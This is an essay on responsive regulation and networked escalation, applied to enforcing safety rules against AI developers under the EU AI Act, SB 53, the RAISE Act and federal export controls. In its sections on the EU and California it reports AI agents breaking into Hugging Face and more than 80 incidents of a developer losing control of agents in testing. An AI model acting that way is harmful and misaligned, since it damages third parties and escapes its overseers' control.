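# Networked escalation: using third parties to press AI firms when state sanctions are weak

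## Why regulators need a credible top sanction, and how strong the sanctions on AI firms are

Responsive regulation is the theory that public agencies enforcing rules against companies should begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only as far as a company's conduct requires. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, gave the theory its standard form in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Australian agencies for transport security and environmental protection, among others, have drawn up their own versions.

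The theory depends on companies believing that the regulator could do something much worse to them, which is largely why persuasion works, but many regulators lack that power. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Peter Drahos proposed that these regulators recruit other organisations that have it, an approach they called networked escalation. Companies that develop AI are a hard test of this approach. They depend on suppliers, investors and distributors who might apply pressure, while the public sanctions on them are new and mostly small. How much outside help a regulator needs depends on how weak those sanctions are.

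### From a quiet word to the loss of a licence

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as an "enforcement pyramid". If a nursing home leaves too few staff on duty at night, the inspector first talks to the manager, explains the rule and asks for a plan. If nothing changes, the regulator sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil penalty (a fine that doesn't require proof of a crime), a criminal prosecution, a suspension of the home's licence and finally revocation, which closes the business. The layers narrow towards the apex, the most severe sanction, because the regulator should need each one less often than the one beneath it.

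In a summary on his website, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of the strategies lower on the pyramid until they fail. One reason is that a conversation costs less than a lawsuit. Another is that inspectors rely on what a firm's staff tell them, and staff who expect a prosecution tell them little. A regulator who finds a deliberate and deadly breach may still go straight to the upper layers, and Braithwaite regards flexible listening as more fundamental to the theory than the pyramid itself.

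Starting at the bottom of the pyramid also helps a regulator who doesn't yet know why a firm broke the rule. Braithwaite's later versions of the pyramid assume three types of firm. A virtuous firm wants to comply, so persuasion is enough. A calculating firm complies when a breach costs more than it earns, so the regulator has to deter it. An incompetent firm can't comply whatever the penalty, so the regulator has to stop it operating or put someone else in charge. The firm's response to each step shows which type it is. If heavy fines have changed nothing, the firm probably can't do what the rule requires. Real companies are mixtures of these types. The safety team may want to comply while the sales department weighs fines against revenue and the engineers have lost track of what their system does.

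### What the apex does for the layers below

Suppose compliance would cost a calculating firm an amount C. At each layer, the firm's expected loss from holding out is the loss L it would suffer at the next layer multiplied by the probability q that the regulator will escalate to that layer. The firm complies if qL is greater than C.

If the pyramid has no top sanction, a firm that ignores a warning letter faces only a civil penalty. If that penalty is less than C, the firm pays and carries on, and the regulator has nothing further to threaten. The firm's lawyers know this from the first friendly meeting, so the missing top sanction weakens every layer below it.

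Without a credible top sanction, a well-meaning firm that spends money on safety will wonder why it bothers when it sees a rival profitably defy the regulator. With one, most firms settle early, and a small agency can save its lawyers for the few that don't. Braithwaite therefore stresses signalling, because firms cooperate at the base of the enforcement pyramid when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate.

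Escalation also has to be reversible. Ayres and Braithwaite built here on the political scientist John Scholz, who had modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well over time by cooperating but each can gain in the short run by cheating. A good strategy in that game is tit for tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats, and forgiving once it cooperates again. If a regulator punishes a firm and then stays punitive, the firm gains nothing by reforming and may as well litigate. Reversibility probably also makes the threat more believable, because agencies make mistakes and officials hesitate to use a sanction they can't take back.

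The evidence for the top sanction itself is thinner than the theory's reputation suggests. In the 1980s Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian agencies and found that some, including the central bank, had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They called these agencies "benign big guns". But a central bank supervises a small number of firms that it knows well, and that alone might explain why it rarely used its powers. Braithwaite also cites a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, who found that single measures had inconsistent effects while combinations deterred more reliably. Their finding supports having several layers of sanctions but doesn't isolate the effect of the top one.

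### Five ways an apex can be weak

A regulator can have a top sanction on paper that firms discount in practice, for any of five reasons:

- The penalty is too small. The firm expects to gain more from the breach than it will pay, and treats the fine as a business expense.
- The penalty is too slow. A case that takes four years does little to deter a firm whose product earns its money in one.
- The firm is beyond the regulator's jurisdiction. Its staff, assets or computers are in another country, or the conduct happens at a stage that the law doesn't reach.
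- The sanction is politically unavailable. The law permits it, but ministers or legislators would step in, perhaps because the firm is a national champion or supplies the army.
- The sanction is too destructive to use. Closing the only hospital in a town punishes the patients, and the hospital's owners know that the regulator knows it.

A fine can be too small and too destructive at once. The law professor John Coffee described this in 1981 and called it the deterrence trap. To deter a calculating firm, the fine F multiplied by the probability p of catching the firm must at least equal the gain G from the breach:

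$$pF \ge G, \quad \text{so} \quad F \ge \frac{G}{p}.$$

But no firm can pay more than its wealth W. If G/p is greater than W, no fine it can pay will deter it. Coffee imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million by breaking the law. If the probability of getting caught is below 10%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the company, which is more than it has.

Even well below that limit, very large fines put employees out of work, leave suppliers unpaid and hurt shareholders who knew nothing of the offence. Judges and prosecutors foresee this and settle for smaller fines, so the largest fine the law allows is often not a credible threat.

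The biggest AI developers are far from Coffee's limit, because the fines in most of the statutes that apply to them are tiny compared with their resources. His worry about destruction applies better to orders that take a model off the market, since other businesses will have built products on that model.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act provides the strongest statutory top sanction. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission couldn't enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

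The Commission's AI Office also has milder tools, which 高 (2026) lists by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a provider to withdraw a model. Before an order, the Act allows a "structured dialogue" in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This range of measures resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

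So far the Office has stayed near the base. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, recalls the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also reports an open letter to the European Council, in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the member states' leaders to ensure that the full range of measures, up to market removal and fines, follows the Commission's questions.

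Four months of questions is roughly what the theory prescribes, so the absence of a fine proves little. The EU's limited capacity to enforce the AI Act is a better reason for doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. The signatories of the open letter complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims. The EU has already failed once to discover an incident itself. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

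Jurisdiction also limits the Commission's sanctions. The Commission can shut a model out of the European market, which is a serious threat to a company that sells there. But it has much less power over an American company's internal experiments on unreleased models, such as the one in which the Hugging Face attack began.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) uses its title phrase for this approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. California does not license developers,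 so it has no licence to revoke. The top penalty is $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In an early test of SB 53 in February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *Fortune*, along with OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told the magazine that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

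New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Nobody has enforced it yet because nobody can. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer commits a violation if it

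- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance,
- fails to report a serious incident on time, normally within 72 hours, or
- breaks its own published safety framework.

Private citizens can't sue under the Act. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, and the developer must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The state doesn't judge whether the model is safe before accepting the filing, so the requirement isn't a safety licence.

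The RAISE Act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a firm at that threshold, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue, or about two days' revenue. The share is smaller for larger firms. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 above $20 billion. That figure is old by the industry's standards, but at that level the same fine would be less than 0.015% of annual revenue.

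| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million a year | Share of $20 billion a year | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | 3% (more if the €15 million figure is higher) | 3%, or $600 million | 11 days |

New York would have to prove about 200 separate violations to match the maximum European fine for a company of OpenAI's size. Violations can add up, and a public finding that a company lied about safety would hurt it more than the fine. Still, a fine of 79 minutes' revenue per violation would not deter a calculating firm that could gain a few weeks' lead over a rival by skipping a required step.

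### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California relied on older laws when it took a frontier developer to court over safety. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the state alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

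The financial penalty in the suit looks even smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000.

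But courts may count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the unfair-competition law and a companion false-advertising statute, because the company had made a very large number of misleading communications in marketing its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, which could hurt it far more than any fixed fine.

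In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

Bonta's office took the steps in a sensible order. It announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in November, four months after the attack. But a contested case with appeals can easily last for years, and OpenAI will release many models in that time.

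The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. If outsiders learn of about one breach in three, then by Coffee's formula a fine has to be at least three times the gain to deter. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act may therefore matter more than the laws' penalties, since they raise the chance of detection. But they do so only if companies report honestly, and the fine for failing to report is again the small one.

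### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption, and federal politicians have been discussing this for AI for a year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would displace state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order alone could not repeal those laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft followed in September.

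None of this had displaced the state laws by November. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier-AI statutes in late October, the third being Illinois. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. But the prospect of pre-emption still does some harm, because a company that thinks a state penalty may disappear within a year has a reason to delay and litigate.

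The Senate draft would remove some sanctions, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also create a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. If it passed in that form, companies would escape some fines of about $1 million but face a regulator that could stop a release, which is a much better top sanction than any state has.

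### The June 2026 withdrawal

By then, the federal government had shown that it could stop a release without a new law. In early June 2026, the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration could not lawfully require licensing without authority from a statute.

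Days later the administration used an existing statute to apply export controls to two Anthropic models: Mythos 5, the company's most capable, and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technology may go to foreigners, and in AI they are best known for restricting chips. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", the Commerce Department acted on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

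This sanction had none of the five weaknesses. Anthropic lost its two best products, the sanction took effect quickly, the government could reach the company, the White House wanted the sanction, and the government could lift it after 19 days without ruining anyone. The record of SB 53 and the AI Act contains nothing comparable.

It also seems to have made later requests more persuasive. Within two weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI may have had reasons of its own, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models, which probably made it take the request more seriously.

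The June action lacked a rule. In the pyramid, a firm knows which conduct moves it up or down a layer. Anthropic's competitors could not learn from the episode which test or safeguard would have kept Fable 5 on sale. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, in remarks that PYMNTS, a business news site, repeated.

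A think tank on the right and one on the left both concluded that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, argued this in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, on the left, did so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, after the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that the government was still withholding it.

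A secret standard can make companies more cautious out of fear, and some of that caution may make models safer. But the companies' main incentive is to stay on good terms with the officials who decide, and an official could use the same power against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office enforce published safety rules, but if OpenAI or Anthropic defies either regulator, that regulator can't order the Commerce Department to act, and the department has no duty to enforce the regulator's rules.

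## How Drahos and Braithwaite's networked escalation works

An inspector who gets nowhere with a firm would ordinarily move up the enforcement pyramid to a heavier sanction. Under networked escalation, the inspector instead turns to another organisation whose decisions the firm has to care about, such as a bank, an auditor, a foreign agency or a newspaper. Braithwaite calls this "enrolling" the organisation, a term he borrows from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A regulator can enrol a third party by persuasion, request, reward, threat or legal duty, so it may be able to enrol a stronger organisation that it has no power to command.

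### Drahos's coordinator and Braithwaite's pyramid

Drahos (2004), in *Towards an International Framework for the Protection of Traditional Group Knowledge*, dealt with a problem that had no regulator. Drug and seed companies sometimes patent products that draw on indigenous groups' knowledge of local plants. The group, the company and the patent office may each be in a different country, and no agency can police the whole process.

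Drahos proposed a Global Bio-Collecting Society to monitor patents that draw on indigenous knowledge. The society, which remains a proposal, would have few powers of its own. If a museum or company broke a group's rules on the use of its knowledge, the first step would be to point that out. If talk failed, the society would pass its evidence to campaigners who could publicise the case, lawyers who could sue, and eventually a patent office that could cancel the patent. Drahos described the society as a "nodal co-ordinator" of these others. He argued that without coordination, one company meets the harshest response first while another meets none, and companies come to distrust the system.

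The word "nodal" comes from a theory that Drahos was developing with Scott Burris, an American public-health lawyer, and Clifford Shearing, a South African criminologist. A node is a point in a network where an actor or group gathers resources and ties that let it steer others. Their 2005 article "Nodal Governance" lists four elements of a node: a way of thinking about the problem, methods for influencing others, resources, and an institutional structure that holds these together. Ministries, committees of chief executives and street gangs can all be nodes.

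Braithwaite adopted the idea within about a year, but its exact origin is a little unclear because he credited different works for it. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005), a working paper published as a journal article in 2006, he credited the draft on traditional knowledge. In *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008), he credited a law-review article from the same year as that draft, Drahos's *Intellectual property and pharmaceutical markets* (2004), and labelled his drawing of the pyramid as adapted from it. A companion article, Drahos's *Securing the Future of Intellectual Property* (2004), has a subtitle about intellectual property owners and their "nodally coordinated enforcement pyramid".

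The networked pyramid is Drahos's idea, which he reached partly by watching how patent owners operate. Braithwaite turned it into general advice for regulators with too little money or power, worked out who could follow that advice, and later defended it against critics.

Braithwaite's 1992 book with Ayres already gave one kind of third party, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a part in enforcement, mainly to stop regulators from getting too friendly with industry. Many readers skipped that chapter. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott withdraws an earlier complaint that Braithwaite's theory centred too much on the state, calling it a misreading.

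### Adding partners layer by layer

At the base of Braithwaite's networked pyramid, the firm regulates itself and the regulator relies on it to do so. If self-regulation fails, the regulator enrols two partners. If the firm still doesn't comply, the regulator enrols two more, and so on to the top. By 2008 Braithwaite wanted the partners to grow in strength as well as number.

Suppose an airline in a small, poor country skips maintenance checks. The country's aviation authority can't afford to inspect the fleet, and ministers won't let it ground the national carrier. The authority first leaves the matter to the airline's own safety department. When the checks still don't happen, it tells the pilots' union and the aircraft manufacturer, then goes to the airline's insurer and the bank that financed the planes. Its last step is to call on the United States Federal Aviation Administration, Braithwaite's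 own example of an agency that a weaker foreign counterpart might enrol. The authority's budget hasn't grown, but the airline now has to worry about its crews, its insurance and its flights to America.

Numbers help because no partner is certain to act. Suppose each one acts with probability w when the regulator asks, and that they all decide independently. The probability P that at least one of n partners acts is

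$$P = 1 - (1 - w)^n.$$

If w is 0.3, the chance that at least one partner acts is 51% with two partners, 76% with four and 88% with six. A calculating firm could reasonably expect any one partner not to act, but it would be unwise to expect that none of the six will.

Real partners don't decide independently, though. A bank may wait to see what the insurer does, and if all six partners earn money from the same firm, the sixth adds little. The action also has to hurt the firm, so one strong partner who is sure to act can be worth more than a dozen who might each send a critical letter.

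De-escalation is also harder than in the ordinary pyramid. A regulator can withdraw its own penalty once a firm reforms, but it can't make a bank reopen a credit line or make the public forget a news story.

### Who can mount the pyramid

Most organisations don't have the connections to escalate this way. Braithwaite draws a network of governance in which only two members, X and Y, have enough ties to keep adding partners. The others could perhaps call on one ally but no one else. Some organisations are even more isolated. *A nodal perspective of governance* mentions "Robinson Crusoe nodes", which operate in relative isolation from other sites of governance.

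X and Y only need ties, so neither has to be a state. Braithwaite sketches a pyramid for a human-rights NGO in a developing country whose government has little interest in protecting rights. The NGO first leaves a company to correct its own abuses. It then publicises the abuses, at first by itself, later with allies such as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch or the American embassy, and finally with a wider group that includes United Nations agencies and investigative journalists. The NGO can use the same pyramid against the government itself.

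Firms can enrol partners too, and some do it in self-defence. If a powerful trade union makes demands that would ruin a company, the company can call in industry associations, friendly officials and lawyers. Braithwaite doesn't object, because two sides that can each hurt the other have a reason to negotiate. But a regulator who enrols partners should expect a well-connected firm to do the same, and large firms usually have more connections than their regulators.

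A weak organisation's best opportunity is often a disagreement among strong ones. In *Global Business Regulation* (2000), a study that relied heavily on interviews, Braithwaite and Drahos found that the powerful rarely share a single interest. An environmental NGO may be able to turn to the European Union for help against an American company, or to the United States for help against a European one. Governments are also divided internally. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter describes states as collections of agencies that often cooperate closely with their counterparts abroad. On that view, California's attorney general might get federal help against an AI developer by winning over one agency that has its own reason to act, rather than the whole federal government.

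Braithwaite also proposes the *qui tam* suit for regulators with weak capacity. An insider reports a fraud on the government and receives part of the money recovered. Under the US False Claims Act, the insider's share is 15% to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it declines and the insider wins alone. Braithwaite puts the recoveries from 1986 to 2003 at more than $12 billion. The reward attracts insiders and lawyers who had no previous contact with the government. The remedy suits breaches with a measurable dollar value, such as overbilling for weapons, because the insider is paid from the money recovered.

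### Nursing homes and auditors

The nursing-home case comes from research Braithwaite did with Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite. British inspectorates had weak legal powers and little money, yet Braithwaite credits them with greatly improving care. One of their methods was to publish inspection reports on the internet. Banks became reluctant to lend to homes that received scathing reports.

Banks had their own reason to care about the inspectors' published findings, so the inspectors didn't need to ask them for a favour. A home with a terrible public record may lose residents or its registration, and then be unable to repay its loan. An owner who would have ignored a warning letter had to think about whether the bank would keep lending.

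Braithwaite's book gives no figures for refused loans or for the quality of care in homes that lost them. The pressure could also backfire, because a home with too few night staff needs money to hire more, which is harder if its bank stops lending. An owner who could already afford the staff will probably hire them, but one close to insolvency may close the home.

Other British bodies have used the press in a similar way. Scott describes research on the prisons inspectorate, the ombudsman and the National Audit Office, which had no formal power to punish the public bodies they oversaw. They advised, sometimes warned, and then relied on the media to name and shame. Publicity was their strongest sanction, but it depended on privately owned news organisations that could ignore the story. Scott calls this "necessity being the parent of imperfect invention" and thinks that, other things being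 equal, a regulator with tough sanctions of its own will do better.

Braithwaite's accounting case is partly hypothetical. He imagines a securities regulator in a developing country getting a multinational accounting firm to report on one of its clients and then check whether the client's managers fix the problems. The case has a factual basis, because Braithwaite and Drahos concluded from their interviews that the big global accounting firms were the most important regulators of corporate fraud and accounting standards in developing economies, ahead of local agencies.

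Auditors have a conflict of interest because the client normally chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much that matters. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private environmental auditors. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

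The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different arrangement, in which the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and a separate team remeasured some of the emissions. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between factories. The regulator had already enrolled auditors before the experiment and received mostly false reassurance, but it got better results after changing whom the auditors had to please.

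### How patent owners enrolled the American government

Drahos's fullest example of networked escalation centres on a private company, the American drug maker Pfizer. In the early 1980s, Pfizer faced competition from manufacturers in countries such as India that could legally copy patented medicines. *Expanding Intellectual Property's Empire* (Drahos 2003) traces how Pfizer's executives, who had no power to change those countries' laws, found people who could change them.

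They planned to write rules on patents and other intellectual property into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade, so that a country could face trade penalties for failing to protect them. Edmund Pratt, Pfizer's chief executive, promoted the plan in speeches to business groups. Other executives took it to the trade associations and councils on which they sat. From 1981 Pratt also chaired a committee of business leaders that advised the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations. The committee urged the government to use every form of pressure it had, including aid money and American votes on World Bank loans.

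The Trade Representative was willing, but he couldn't get intellectual property into the coming round of trade talks without support from Europe and Japan, and their governments showed little interest. In March 1986 Pratt and John Opel, the chairman of IBM, formed a coalition of 13 large American companies. The companies' chief executives contacted their counterparts abroad, and the coalition sent delegations to Europe in June and Japan in August. European and Japanese companies then pressed their own governments. In September the ministers who launched the talks put intellectual property on the agenda. The talks produced the 1994 TRIPS agreement (Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights), which requires World Trade Organization members to meet minimum standards of protection.

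Meanwhile, the United States was using its own trade penalties under Section 301 of the Trade Act. In 1987 the American drug makers' trade association complained about Brazil, which did not grant patents on medicines. The United States put tariffs of 100% on about $39 million of Brazilian goods in October 1988 and lifted them in 1990, after Brazil promised to change its law. Drahos (2001), in *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights*, considers the use of Section 301 against Brazil and India particularly important because both countries had frustrated the companies for decades.

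IP Justice's *Special 301 in Action* describes a related procedure, Special 301, that puts the escalation on a yearly timetable. Around the end of April, offending countries are identified by the Trade Representative, who relies partly on information from industry groups and then has 30 days to open an investigation of the worst offenders, unless that would harm American economic interests. The government can impose tariffs as the final step in an escalation that begins with evidence from companies.

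This case is strong evidence that networks are powerful, but poor evidence that weak actors can use them to win. Pratt had money, expert staff and access to the president's trade officials. The United States was also the world's main exporter of intellectual property, so it had its own reasons to want TRIPS. Nobody can say how much of the agreement it would have won without Pfizer. The case does show that networked escalation serves private ends as readily as public ones. Drahos calls the campaign "private nodal governance" and thinks the resulting rules seriously harm poor countries, including through the price of medicines.

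Weaker players did have a success in 2001. African governments challenged the effect of patents on access to medicines, while NGOs supplied technical expertise and campaigned around the world. At the end of that year, World Trade Organization members adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health, which the American drug industry saw as a setback.

The United States responded by seeking what it wanted in agreements with one country at a time. Its 2003 agreement with Singapore limited when the government could license others to use a patent, which TRIPS had left much more open. The NGOs had been effective partly because they could concentrate on a single, visible forum, and they largely lost that advantage when the stronger side moved to other forums.

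### Wood and Shearing's objection, and seven principles in reply

Jennifer Wood and Clifford Shearing, who study policing, agree that regulators should look for partners. But in *Imagining Security* (2007) they object that the pyramid makes officials think in layers and look upward for a bigger agency or a heavier sanction, so they may overlook people nearby who understand the problem better. Shearing had already identified local capacity and knowledge as the main virtue of nodal governance in *Nodal Governance, Democracy, and the New 'Denizens'*.

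One of Shearing's examples is a factory where workers kept stealing tools. The managers set up a tool library instead of escalating from warnings to dismissals to the police. Workers could borrow what they wanted if they returned it soon, and the workers did return the tools.

Braithwaite largely accepts the criticism. He builds on Wood and Shearing's work to produce seven principles, which he illustrates with Portuguese riot police whom he studied in Timor-Leste in 2006. In condensed form, he advises a regulator to:

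1. consider every softer option before a harder one, and be ready to rethink the rule at stake;
2. use discussion with the people affected to improve the rules, or to repeal them;
3. prefer supplying what people lack to regulating them;
4. go straight to coercion if that will take less force overall than a string of failed steps;
5. look sideways for partners, especially ones who can calm the situation, before escalating upward;
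6. search widely for partners with the missing power if upward escalation is necessary, including other weak actors who would be strong together;
7. belong to an organisation that visibly can and will go to the top of the pyramid, or work with one that does.

When people in Timor-Leste fought over their turn at a water tap, the sensible response was to add a second tap. When two gangs were throwing rocks at each other, a sensible response might be to send a nun whom both sides respected, protected by police shields, to talk to their leaders.

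Advising regulators to look sideways for help meets most of what Wood and Shearing asked for. But the seventh principle brings back the need for a credible severe sanction at the apex, and a regulator who lacks one is told to find a partner who has it. The Australian police in Timor-Leste could use a gentle style partly because they could call in the Portuguese, and young men who had been throwing rocks often dropped them and dispersed when the Portuguese arrived. Networked escalation therefore still needs a severe sanction, but someone other than the regulator can hold it.

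### Evidence that enrolled third parties change conduct

Apart from the Gujarat experiment, the evidence so far comes from history and field observation. It shows that third parties sometimes act and that firms or governments sometimes give way, but it can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the pressure.

Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) uses interviews to study informal agreements under which companies such as Google, PayPal, eBay and Visa withheld services from websites that sold counterfeit goods or distributed pirated material. Trademark and copyright owners wanted these agreements, and American, British and EU officials pressed the companies to accept them. The companies often agreed to do more than the law required. In the United States, the agreements put into practice much of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that Congress shelved in 2012 after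 mass protests.

Her interviews are good evidence that governments can enrol very large companies without passing a law, but they can't show how far sales of counterfeits fell. A seller who loses one website or payment account can often open another, so a count of closed accounts would overstate the effect.

Researchers have measured effects more directly in "third-party policing", in which police work through people, such as landlords, who have some control over where offenders live or gather. In *Improving the Management of Rental Properties with Drug Problems* (1998), John Eck and Julie Wartell studied 121 San Diego rental properties where police had already acted against drugs. They randomly divided the owners into three groups. One heard nothing more, one received a letter offering help, and one had to meet a detective who threatened legal action over the property.

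Owners who got the letter or met the detective evicted more drug offenders than owners who were not contacted. Over the next six months, recorded crime at properties whose owners had met the detective fell by more than half relative to properties whose owners were not contacted. The letter had no clear effect on crime. In a trial across 100 sites in Oakland, California, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2000, *Civil Remedies and Drug Control*) found that pressure on landlords from police and city inspectors reduced drug problems more than ordinary patrols did.

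The US National Academies reviewed this research in *Proactive Policing* (2018) and concluded, from a small number of rigorous studies, that third-party policing reduces crime and disorder in the short term. They had less evidence on lasting effects and did not calculate an average effect across studies.

These trials support the general idea that pressure on one party can change what another does, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A landlord can evict a drug dealer and then watch the building, and the San Diego police could threaten the landlord with a lawsuit that might stop him from using the building. A state attorney general has much less to threaten a trillion-dollar cloud company with when asking it to cut off one of its largest customers.

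Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme, makes large companies responsible for how the smaller firms they buy from and sell to handle chemicals. Braithwaite cites it as a way to reach firms that inspectors have no time to visit, but the large companies themselves faced little threat. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared American members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, when the programme had no effective penalty for members who did badly. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox measured only the members' own plants, not their suppliers', but companies that were slow to clean up their own plants were probably not strict with other firms.

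## When a third party can and will put pressure on a developer

A regulator who wants a third party to put pressure on an AI developer needs one with both the power and the motive to act. The San Diego landlords had both once a detective had threatened them. Two American law professors, Reinier Kraakman and Rory Van Loo, have worked out much of what to look for.

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries, but might be able to prevent it. A company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an accountant to approve them, so the law can punish an accountant who gives that approval. The accountant is a gatekeeper, a third party who can prevent misconduct by refusing the cooperation it depends on.

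Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
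4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

He also counted the cost to innocent customers, since a nervous gatekeeper may pester or turn away people who have done nothing wrong.

The small fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely meet the first condition. Hu (2021), *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, adds a case Kraakman did not discuss, where the wrongdoer is abroad and hard for prosecutors to reach. The second condition is reversed for networked escalation. Kraakman was asking whether a new liability was worth creating, and it isn't if gatekeepers already have good reasons to act. For a regulator looking for partners, gatekeepers who already have those reasons are the best place to start.

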